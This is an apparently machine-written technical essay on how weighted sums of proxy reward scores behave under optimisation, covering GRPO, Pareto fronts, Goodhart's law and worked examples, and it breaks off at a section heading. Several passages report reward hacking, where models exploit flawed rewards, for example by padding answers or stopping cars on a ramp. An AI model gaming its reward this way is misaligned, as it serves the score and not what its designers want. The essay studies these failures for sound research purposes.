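# Weighted sums of proxy scores under optimisation: what happens when the components compete

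## Proxies, weighted sums and optimisers

People who build AI systems usually want several things from a system and can measure only some of them. They often score each measurable thing separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Training then changes the system to raise the total. This works tolerably while the scores rise together. When raising one score tends to lower another, the outcome depends on easily overlooked details of the sum and the training method.

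Consider a language model that should answer correctly, in the right format and without rambling. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, trained models to answer questions about images, using this reward:

$$R = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.2 \times \text{format} + \text{length penalty}$$

The accuracy score ranges from 0 to 1 and usually comes from comparing the model's final answer with a reference answer. The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the required places and 0 if they aren't, with 0.5 for some smaller errors. The length penalty is zero for most responses. It starts 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before the maximum length and falls linearly to −1 at the maximum.

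A short, correct, well-formatted response earns 1.0, and a wrong one with perfect formatting earns 0.2. A correct, well-formatted response that runs to the maximum length earns 0, less than the wrong one. The designers may have wanted this, since responses that long are expensive, but this ranking is hard to see from the weights 0.8 and 0.2 alone.

Rewards of this form are common. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a tool in an open-source training library, accepts several reward functions and adds up their outputs, with weights if the developer sets them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a five-part version for reasoning models, which adds rewards for the answer, the intermediate steps and the format, and subtracts penalties for unsafe content and length. It recommends that the answer term usually dominate.

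### The parts of the sum

The true objective is what the designers want, which no one can measure in full. A proxy is a measurable score that they use in place of all or part of it. Proxies come from human ratings, other AI models or automatic checks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified if it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. By that definition, a proxy can get every absolute value wrong without being misspecified, provided it puts outputs in the right order.

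Each proxy that enters the sum is a component. With $K$ components $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the composite score is

$$F = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

and the $w$'s are the stated weights, the numbers the designer writes down. In the *Vero* reward $K$ is 3 and the stated weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity make a reward harder to cheat, because a model cannot maximise the total through helpfulness alone. Their experiments partly support this. Adding attribute scores to a single overall preference score helped when they trained a model against the reward. But when they used the reward to pick among finished responses, the combination did worse than the overall score alone, which they put down to weak attribute scores.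 The argument also has a limit that better data would not remove, because a sum lets a large gain on one component offset a loss on another.

### Three ways to push the score up

An optimiser is any procedure that looks for outcomes with a higher $F$. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, and the procedure returns the one with the highest $F$.

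Step-by-step search starts from one outcome and tries a small change. It keeps the change if $F$ rises and undoes it otherwise, then tries another. It stops when no small change raises $F$, even if a larger one would.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the model routinely produces the kind of response that best-of-n would have to find by generating several and picking the highest-scoring one.

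Optimisation pressure is how hard the search pushes on the score. For best-of-n the natural measure is $n$, and for the other two it is the number of steps. To compare methods, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it measures how far the optimised responses have moved from what the starting model would have written. For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues use the formula

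$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0 for a single response, about 1.4 for ten and about 5 for 405. Extra candidates buy less and less distance. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, take a broader view and count anything that widens the range of behaviours within the optimiser's reach, including a larger model or finer control over its actions.

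Optimisation pressure matters because a proxy tends to track the true objective at first and then stop tracking it. Researchers study this by using a separate "gold" reward model as the true objective, so that they can measure both scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the gold score at first grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declines past some point. Optimising a proxy beyond that point is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning moves further from the starting model for the same amount of improvement or damage. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods.

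Designers can restrain reinforcement learning by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, but many no longer do. Hugging Face sets the penalty to zero by default, citing studies that found it unnecessary, and Sarch and colleagues removed it to allow freer updates.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Much of the evidence on competing components comes from one reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how good a response one should expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each response with its siblings. For every prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward function scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives an advantage:

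$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.

Here are four short responses to one prompt, scored with the *Vero* weights. The length penalty is zero for all of them.

| Response | Accuracy | Format | F | Advantage |
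|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.41. (That divides the squared deviations by four. Some implementations divide by three, and the advantages shrink to ±1.05 and ±0.63. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards.)

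The advantage is relative, so the same response can have a positive advantage in one group and a negative one in another. In a worked example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, four responses score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The response that scores 0.5 has an advantage of −0.30 because the group mean is 0.625. Grouped with three failures, it would have had a positive advantage. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Only the total $F$ enters the formula, so two responses in a group with equal totals get equal advantages, whether the points came from accuracy or from formatting.

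### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Some outcomes are better than others whatever the weights. Outcome X Pareto-dominates outcome Y if X is at least as good on every component and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. From a point on the front, raising one component requires lowering another.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, and tried several ways of combining them. The table shows results on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest. GDPO, their variant of GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

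| Outcome | Correct answers | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A: before this training | 55.4% | 14.4% |
| B: GRPO on the plain sum | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| C: GDPO on the same two rewards | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| D: GDPO, length credit only for correct answers | 57.7% | 87.7% |

On a chart with accuracy on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis, C lies above and to the right of B, so C dominates B. D dominates A in the same way. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because D solves more problems and C breaks the length limit less often. The front among these four outcomes therefore consists of C and D, and choosing between them requires a view about how many correct answers brevity is worth. Anyone who cares only about these two numbers should prefer C to B, however they weigh them.

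The real front may lie even further out, since it includes every model that someone could have trained, and nobody has a list of those. It is also defined by the measured scores, so an outcome on it can be poor by the true objective if the scores no longer track what they were meant to measure.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives some of the plainest examples.

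- Regressional: choosing the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also chooses for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height would suggest.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into territory where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so its top readings understate the damage to expect.
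- Causal: an action raises the proxy without raising the goal, because the two were correlated for some other reason. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals manipulates the proxy. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Every imperfect measure has regressional error from the start, but the other variants can stay hidden. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation power grows. If that is roughly right, a proxy that passed its tests under light optimisation has been tested only for the variants that appear early.

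Manheim and Garrabrant work with a single metric and remark that several metrics follow similar dynamics. This is partly true of a composite score, since it is itself one number and all four of their variants of Goodhart's law can affect the whole score or any component. But a sum can also go wrong while every component still tracks what it should, and they did not design the four variants for that case.

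### Three faults that look alike

If $F$ rises steadily during training but the resulting system is disappointing, there are at least three possible causes, each requiring a different fix.

A component may be a poor measure of its goal. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the goal was short commutes, but the reward used average vehicle speed. Small models learned to merge cars onto a highway with little disruption. Larger models stopped the merging car on its ramp. This kept traffic moving fast on the highway, where most of the cars were, so the average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

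A weighted sum may also leave out something that matters. In the same paper's simulation of an epidemic, the true objective covered health, the economy and political cost, but the reward left out political cost. Larger models brought in restrictions early, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of restrictions low, but it incurred a political cost.

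Sound components may also be combined badly. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports on small language models that had to commit to a set of items, and an exact checker scored the result. The original reward had seven terms. It gave 0.25 for a sufficient set and a further 0.20 for an exactly right one, and the models padded their answers with surplus items. The revised reward gave 0.15 for sufficiency and 0.50 for exactness, and added a penalty for surplus items. The repair therefore involved both new weights and a new component, a mixture that is common in real cases.

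Pan and colleagues classify faulty rewards a little differently. They use "misweighting" for rewards that contain the right concerns in the wrong proportions, and they treat both the speed proxy and the omission of politics as a wrong choice of concepts. Of the nine faulty rewards they built, five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those five the decline came as a sudden change in behaviour as the models grew larger.

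A chart of $F$ looks much the same in all three situations. Charts of the separate components help with one of them, where sound components are combined badly. One of the curves will then often be flat or falling, and in the worst case the main component collapses while a perfectly accurate secondary one sits at its maximum. Hugging Face's trainer records the average of each reward function alongside the total, so these curves are available. A component that measures badly may still produce a rising curve, so the designer has to check a sample of outputs against a better measurement, such as actual commute times. When a concern has no component, there is no curve to inspect, and someone has to read the outputs for problems that nobody thought to score.

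## Which outcome a weighted sum selects

Suppose that every component measures its goal well and that the search always finds the attainable outcome with the highest composite score. Real training may stop short of that outcome or reach it indirectly. The outcome is still worth studying by itself, because any flaw in it comes from the sum, and more training won't remove it.

### Weights as an exchange rate

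In a sum with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, one unit of $s_1$ adds as much to the total as $w_1/w_2$ units of $s_2$. In the *Vero* reward, a point of accuracy counts as much as four points of format. A change that lowers average accuracy by 2 percentage points and raises the format score by 10 therefore increases the total, whether or not the designers would accept that trade.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weight on each mineral in the sum is its price per kilo. If the owner only wants money and the prices are fixed, the weighted sum is exactly right. It becomes an approximation when the acceptable trade-off between components depends on how much of each there already is. For example, someone reading a ten-page answer might give up a little accuracy for a shorter one, but refuse the same trade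 when the answer is two sentences long.

Only the ratio of the weights affects which outcome comes out on top, so for two components $A$ and $B$ it is enough to write

$$F = wA + (1-w)B$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. On a chart with $A$ on the horizontal axis and $B$ on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same $F$ lie on a straight line with slope $-w/(1-w)$. Raising $F$ slides this line outwards without tilting it, and the optimum is the last attainable point that the line touches. If both weights are positive, this point is always on the Pareto front, because an outcome that dominated it would have a higher $F$.

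In Liu and colleagues' experiment on accuracy and brevity, two models were undominated. The more accurate one scored 4.6 points higher on accuracy and 12.1 points lower on brevity, so a weighted sum selects it only if $w$, the weight on accuracy, is above about 0.72. Equal weights, which a designer might think neutral, would select the model that solves fewer problems.

### A bulging front and a sagging front

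The selected outcome depends on the shape of the front as well as the weights. Suppose the front is the quarter circle $A^2 + B^2 = 1$ from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and every point on or inside it is attainable. The sliding line last touches the curve where their slopes are equal, which is where $A/B = w/(1-w)$. Equal weights give 0.71 on both components. At $w = 0.6$ the ratio is 1.5, and the optimum moves to 0.83 on $A$ and 0.55 on $B$.

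The front $\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B} = 1$ has the same two end points but curves towards the origin between them, passing through (0.25, 0.25). The slopes again agree at one point, but here that point has the lowest $F$ on the front. With equal weights, $F$ is 0.25 there and 0.5 at each end. The search therefore goes to one of the ends, and which one depends only on whether $w$ is above or below 0.5.

| $w$ | Optimum on the bulging front | Optimum on the sagging front |
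|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.11, 0.99) | (0, 1) |
| 0.4 | (0.55, 0.83) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie |
| 0.6 | (0.83, 0.55) | (1, 0) |
| 0.9 | (0.99, 0.11) | (1, 0) |

Mathematicians call the bulging front convex and the sagging one non-convex or concave. (Usage varies because many textbooks minimise instead of maximising, which turns the pictures upside down.) *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) sets out a theorem that every point on a convex front where the rate of exchange between the components is finite and not zero is an optimum for some choice of positive weights. On the quarter circle, the theorem covers every point except the two ends, which need a weight of zero on one component.

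A front can also bulge in some places and sag in others. If a string were pulled tight around the outside of the attainable set, some choice of weights would select each point on the front that the string touched, and no choice would select the points it passed over. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, call these unreachable stretches a serious drawback of the method. Emmerich and Deutz add that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions, which makes them risky for someone who doesn't know the shape of the front in advance. Almost no one training an AI system knows that shape in advance.

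A weighted sum can miss most of the front even when the front is straight. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, studied strings of zeros and ones with two scores. Both scores reward ones in most positions, but in the last $k$ positions one score rewards ones and the other rewards zeros. The front has $k+1$ points, all on a straight line. If $w$ is above 0.5, the optimum has ones in all of the last $k$ positions, and if $w$ is below 0.5, it has zeros in all of them. At exactly 0.5, every point on the front ties. A search that returns one optimum for each weight therefore finds at most three points, however many weights the designer tries. When $k$ is 100, it misses at least 98 of the 101 points.

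### Compromises that no weights can reach

The same thing happens with a short list of options. Suppose a model can write an explanation that is thorough but unreadable, scoring (1, 0) on thoroughness and readability, or one that is readable but empty, scoring (0, 1). It can also write a compromise that scores 0.45 on both. None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

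The compromise has $F = 0.45$ whatever the weights. The two extremes have $F = w$ and $F = 1-w$, and one of these is always at least 0.5, so the weighted sum never selects the compromise. A better compromise that scores 0.6 on both components is selected for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, because both extremes then score below 0.6. In general, a compromise that scores $c$ on both components can be selected only if $c$ is above 0.5, and only for $w$ between $1-c$ and $c$. At $c = 0.51$, the designer would have to set $w$ between 0.49 and 0.51.

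Someone may still have good reasons to want the option that no weights select. In the 2014 survey, the mine's owner can send the equipment to a site with only one mineral, a site with only the other, or a site with less of both. The owner prefers the mixed site, perhaps because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If that site's yields are low enough, no pair of prices gives it the highest weighted sum. The survey concludes that the owner's preferences are not linear, so a weighted sum is the wrong way to represent them.

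### Randomising between the extremes

A model that answers many prompts can also write the thorough explanation half the time and the readable one the other half. It then averages 0.5 on both components, which beats the compromise that scores 0.45 on both. The survey has a similar example with three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Flipping a coin between the first two yields an average of 1.5 on each component, compared with 1 for always taking the third.

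Every output fails completely on one component, but the average doesn't show this. Half the readers get an explanation they can't follow, and the other half get one with nothing in it. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. A mining company can sell the combined output of many days, but according to the survey, flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the choice as whether to judge the average outcome or to judge each outcome and then average. Suppose an outcome is only as good as its worse component. If we average first, the coin flip is worth 0.5 and beats the compromise at 0.45. If we judge each output first, the coin flip is worth 0, because every output scores 0 on one component. A weighted sum gives the same number in either order, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that is balanced in every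 answer from one that is balanced only on average.

Randomising between policies fills in the dent in a sagging front, but the weighted sum still gives the optimiser no reason to settle on a balanced mixture. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) works out the geometry for a standard model of step-by-step decisions. With randomised policies, the attainable long-run averages form a solid shape with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies without randomness, and the points on an edge come only from mixing the two corners at its ends. On a flat edge, the sum behaves as it does on Zheng's straight front. At one exact weight all the mixtures tie, and at any other weight one of the corners scores highest.

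*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the common objection that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of the front in language-model training. If a model could represent every possible mixture of behaviours, the front of its average scores would have no such parts. But real models have limited capacity, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even for linear models trained on several tasks at once, weighted sums of the task losses cannot in general trace out the whole front. So the objection is sound for models that can't represent every mixture, and for anyone who judges outputs one at a time.

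A KL penalty changes the picture more than randomising does by itself. It charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, so putting all the probability on one kind of response becomes expensive. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that the optimum then moves smoothly as the weights change. In the simplest case, with a single prompt, the best probability for a response $y$ is

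$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{F(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take the three explanations again, with the weak compromise at 0.45 and equal starting probabilities, and set $\beta$ to 0.05, the value that Jiang and colleagues used to train a language model. The average scores are then:

| $w$ | Average thoroughness | Average readability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
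| 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The penalty turns the jump into a very steep slope, which gets steeper as $\beta$ shrinks and becomes a jump again when there is no penalty. The penalty also makes the absolute size of the weights matter, since doubling both weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### Jumps and kinks

Seoane and Solé (2013), in *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics*, compared these effects to phase transitions in physics, such as water boiling at a particular temperature. They found that the shape of the front determines how the optimum changes as the weight moves gradually from one end of its range to the other.

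| Shape of the front | What the optimum does as the weight changes |
|---|---|
| Smooth bulge | Moves gradually |
| Sharp corner, or an end where the slope is neither flat nor vertical | Stays in place over a range of weights, then starts to move |
| Dent | Jumps across the dent at one critical weight |
| Straight stretch | Jumps from one end to the other, with every point tied at the critical weight |

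When an optimum stays in place and then starts to move, a graph of any of its properties has a kink at the point where it starts to move. Physicists would call this a second-order transition and the jump a first-order transition.

*Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) gives an example of the straight stretch in a model of language. The sum weighs the effort of speakers, who would like few words to choose from, against the effort of hearers, who would like no ambiguity. The best language has a single word for everything on one side of the critical weight and a separate word for each object on the other. Languages that resemble real ones are optimal only at the critical weight.

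Seoane and Solé's most detailed example, in *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks* (2015), is a network whose points sit evenly around a circle. The designer chooses which pairs to link, aiming to keep both the total length of the links and the average number of hops between points low. When the weight on hops is above about 0.59, the best network links every point to every other. As the weight falls below 0.59, the network loses links, longest first. At about 0.34 it changes abruptly into a star, in which all the points connect through one hub. The star includes some of the long links that the other networks have already dropped, so there is no gradual route from one to the other. No weight selects the Pareto-optimal networks that lie between them, in the dent in the Pareto front.

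The jump comes from how Seoane and Solé measured the two goals as well as from the networks themselves. When they kept the same possible networks but measured the path between two points by physical length instead of hops, the dent and the jump both disappeared, although kinks remained near 0.28 and 0.98.

The two fronts from earlier show why this can happen. If we replace the scores $A$ and $B$ on the sagging front with their fourth roots, $a$ and $b$, the equation $\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B} = 1$ becomes $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, which is the quarter circle. Taking fourth roots doesn't change how either component ranks the outcomes, but equal weights now select the outcome that originally scored 0.25 on both components, which no weights could select before. A proxy that ranks every outcome correctly can therefore make good compromises impossible to select because of the spacing between its scores.

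There is some evidence of similar jumps in neural networks. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) trained networks to minimise their prediction error plus a weighted penalty on the size of their parameters, and raised the weight step by step. At a high enough weight, the parameters shrink to almost nothing and the network no longer performs the task. The error changed smoothly up to that point in networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but jumped in networks with two. A network with two hidden layers that learned to recognise handwritten digits went through four further transitions before it reached that point. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes these as a hierarchy, with each transition separating two levels of accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because one of the two terms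 measures the network's parameters rather than its outputs. The training was also an imperfect search, and Ersoy and Wiesner note that its discrete steps can bring on a transition early.

### Tuning the weights in small steps

Designers often set weights by training a model, looking at the result, adjusting a weight slightly and training again. This assumes that a small adjustment will have a small effect, which is true only for some Pareto fronts.

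When the components don't really compete, the choice of weights makes little difference and dents in the front don't matter. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and turn it into an agent, that do well on two objectives. On one benchmark, the front held just two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have picked it.

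When the components do compete, equal changes in the weights can produce very unequal changes in the outcome. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, using evenly spaced weights on two rewards, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the facts. The largest gap between neighbouring results was about 5.9 times the smallest. In a standard test problem that trades the value of treasure against the time taken to reach it, the ratio was about 17. They then repeatedly measured the gaps and moved the weights closer together where the gaps were large. This reduced the two ratios to about 2.9 and 1.5, although the language-model figure varied a lot between evaluations.

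A weight can matter even when changing it has no effect. The optimum may be at a corner of the front, as the fully linked network is for every weight above 0.59, and the next adjustment may move it.

A jump is harder to deal with. Suppose that $w = 0.4$ gives a model that is all readability and $w = 0.6$ gives one that is all thoroughness. The designer can try 0.5, then 0.45 or 0.55, and so on, halving the interval each time. If the front bulges, the results at the two ends of the interval will get closer together, even if the slope is steep. If there is a dent or a straight stretch between them, they will stay just as far apart, however narrow the interval becomes. If the results haven't started to converge after five or six halvings, the designer can reasonably suspect that no weight will give anything in between. The designer then has to find a better compromise for the optimiser to choose,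 measure the components differently, or combine them by another rule, such as taking the lower of the two scores.

Starting each run from the previous model saves computing time, but it can put the jump in the wrong place. Near a dent, the old optimum often remains better than everything close to it after it has stopped being the best overall. In Seoane and Solé's network problem, a search that only makes small changes could stay with the star until the weight on hops reached about 0.57, although the star stops being the best network at 0.34. If the weight were then lowered, the search could keep the densely linked network until around 0.2. At a weight of 0.45, the search could therefore return the star if the weight had been rising, or the densely linked network if it had been falling.

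## Why one component can stall or fall while the total rises

Training takes many small steps, and a component can fall on many of them while the total keeps rising. Sometimes the component recovers later in the same run. Some short algebra explains both the fall and the recovery, and a designer can use it to decide what to record to diagnose problems.

### What one small step does

Suppose that each training step moves the model's parameters a short distance along the gradient of the composite score. This gradient is the weighted sum $w_1 g_1 + \dots + w_K g_K$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the component $s_i$. Each $g_i$ has one number for each parameter and points in the direction that raises $s_i$ fastest. Its length $|g_i|$ is the rate at which $s_i$ rises in that direction.

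To find the effect of a step on $s_i$, take the dot product of $g_i$ and the step, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. With $t$ as a measure of training time, this gives

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = w_i |g_i|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j \, g_i \cdot g_j$$

The term $w_i|g_i|^2$ comes from the component's own weight and is never negative. The other terms, called cross terms, are positive when the two gradients are less than a right angle apart and negative when they are further apart. The component falls when the cross terms add up to a negative number larger in magnitude than its own term. The composite score doesn't fall, because its rate of change is the squared length of its own gradient.

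Take a model with two parameters, where $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 2)$. With weights of 0.5 each, the step points along $(-0.5, 1)$. The first component then changes at a rate of −0.5 and the second at +3, so the total rises at 1.25. Other weights give different results:

| $w_1$ | Rate of $s_1$ | Rate of $s_2$ | Rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | +3.00 | +1.25 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | +2.00 | +0.68 |
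| 0.67 | 0 | +1.33 | +0.44 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| 0.85 | +0.55 | −0.50 | +0.39 |

The first component rises only if $w_1$ is above 2/3, and both rise if $w_1$ is between 2/3 and 0.8. At equal weights, $s_1$ falls even though some step would improve both components, because the optimiser takes a different step that raises the total faster. Some small step raises both components unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do on a smooth stretch of the Pareto front.

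*ORPG* (2026), a method for training language models on several rewards, distinguishes the directions of the gradients, which determine whether the components help or hinder each other, from their relative lengths, which determine how much each contributes to the sum. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) attributes most of the harm from adding gradients to conflicting directions. In the example, length matters too. If $g_2$ kept its direction but were half as long, $s_1$ would rise for any $w_1$ above 0.5.

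This rule is exact only for very small steps and exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, so the total can dip by chance. Most optimisers also rescale the step separately for each parameter, which can change the size or sign of a cross term.

### What picking the best of several responses does

A similar rule applies to best-of-n sampling. Suppose that the component scores of a model's responses follow a joint normal distribution. For every point by which a response's total $F$ exceeds the average, its expected score on $s_i$ differs from the average $s_i$ by $\text{Cov}(s_i, F)/\text{Var}(F)$. The covariance is positive if responses with a high $s_i$ tend to have a high total, and negative if they tend to have a low one.

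The total of the winning response exceeds the average by $\text{sd}(F) \times e_n$. Here sd is the standard deviation and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Multiplying the two expressions gives

$$\text{expected gain in } s_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(s_i, F)}{\text{sd}(F)} \, e_n$$

The covariance breaks up in the same way as the gradient rule did:

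$$\text{Cov}(s_i, F) = w_i \text{Var}(s_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j \text{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

A component's spread takes the place of the length of its gradient, and the correlation between two components takes the place of the angle.

Suppose that components $s_1$ and $s_2$ have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.5, and that both weights are 0.5. The covariance of $s_1$ with the total is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$, and for $s_2$ it is 3.75. The standard deviation of the total is 1.32. Picking the best of 16 responses therefore lowers $s_1$ by about 0.33 and raises $s_2$ by about 5.0. To make $s_1$ rise, the designer would have to set $w_1$ above 0.6.

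Adding candidates doesn't help. With 100 candidates, the changes are −0.47 and +7.1, in the same proportion as before. If the scores are normally distributed, $n$ affects the size of each component's gain or loss but not its direction. A designer can therefore predict the direction before running any selection, by scoring a few hundred ordinary responses on every component and calculating the covariances.

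### Covariance in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes some responses more common at the expense of others, so covariance is useful there too. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour gains weight under GRPO in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. Because advantages average zero within a group, this product equals the covariance between the behaviour and the advantage.

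A common behaviour with a small advantage can spread faster than a rare one with a large advantage. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are short and have an average advantage of 0.3, while 2% are correct and have an average advantage of 2. Multiplying each share by its average advantage gives 0.12 for brevity and 0.04 for correctness, so brevity spreads three times as fast at first.

Biologists use an equation of the same kind, the Price equation, to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses it to study how behaviour spreads among people. The equation's selection term is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Its transmission term covers systematic differences between individuals and their descendants, such as those caused by mutation.

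Some researchers apply similar reasoning to the habits that AI models pick up in training. The simplest hypothesis, according to *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a pattern of thinking becomes more common during training if it correlates with high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

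### One run from start to finish

The gradients change as the parameters move, so a component that falls early in a run can rise later. Here is a small example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

$$A = 0.2y - 0.5x \qquad B = 1 - e^{-3x}$$

$A$ might be correctness and $B$ brevity. Raising $x$ improves $B$ quickly, up to a limit of 1, but lowers $A$. Raising $y$ improves $A$ slowly and doesn't affect $B$. Training starts at $x = y = 0$ and follows the gradient of $A + B$, so $y$ grows at a steady rate of 0.2 and $x$ grows at a rate of $3e^{-3x} - 0.5$.

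| Time | $A$ | $B$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 1.2 | −0.23 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 3 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 7.5 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

At the start, $B$ is so steep that the optimiser raises $x$ rapidly, and most of the fall in $A$ happens by time 0.25. As $B$ flattens, $x$ grows more slowly, and at about time 1.2 the slow gains in $A$ from $y$ begin to outweigh the losses from $x$. $A$ doesn't return to its starting value until about time 7.5, so the recovery takes more than five times as long as the fall. Someone who stopped the run at time 3 would see a large gain on $B$ and a loss on $A$, and might conclude that the gain required the loss.

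$A$ recovers only because changes in $y$ can raise it. The increase in $x$ lowers $A$ by about 0.30, and the optimiser never reverses that increase. If $y$ had no effect on $A$, $A$ would fall to −0.30 and stay there.

A full run with one easy component and one hard one can have four phases:

1. Both components rise. A model whose responses often run out of space before they reach an answer can improve on brevity and correctness together by finishing sooner.
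2. The easy component rises and the hard one falls. The example starts here, because the gradients of $A$ and $B$ are already about 158 degrees apart.
3. The easy component levels off and the hard one recovers.
4. The model reaches the Pareto front. More training on the same weights changes nothing, but new weights can still exchange one component for the other.

The example never reaches the front, because $y$ can grow without limit. Suppose instead that $y$ is capped at 3, which it reaches at time 15. The run then stops at 0.30 on $A$ and 0.83 on $B$. If the designer doubles the weight on $A$ and resumes training, $x$ shrinks from 0.60 to 0.37, $A$ rises to 0.42 and $B$ falls to 0.67.

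Not every run has all four phases. The hard component may never fall, or it may fall so far that training can't bring it back.

Best-of-n can produce the same dip and recovery if one component has a ceiling, since the scores are then no longer normally distributed. Suppose half of a model's responses are short and earn 2 points for brevity, and the other half are long and earn none. Quality averages 0 among the short responses and 1 among the long ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each half. Average quality is 0.5 for a single response but only 0.20 for the best of four, judged by quality plus brevity, because at least one of the four is usually short and a short response nearly always wins. Average quality then rises to 0.35 for the best of 16 and 0.56 for the best of 100, because there are more short responses to choose from and, since they all tie on brevity, the one with the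 highest quality ranks first among them.

### Length and correctness in real training

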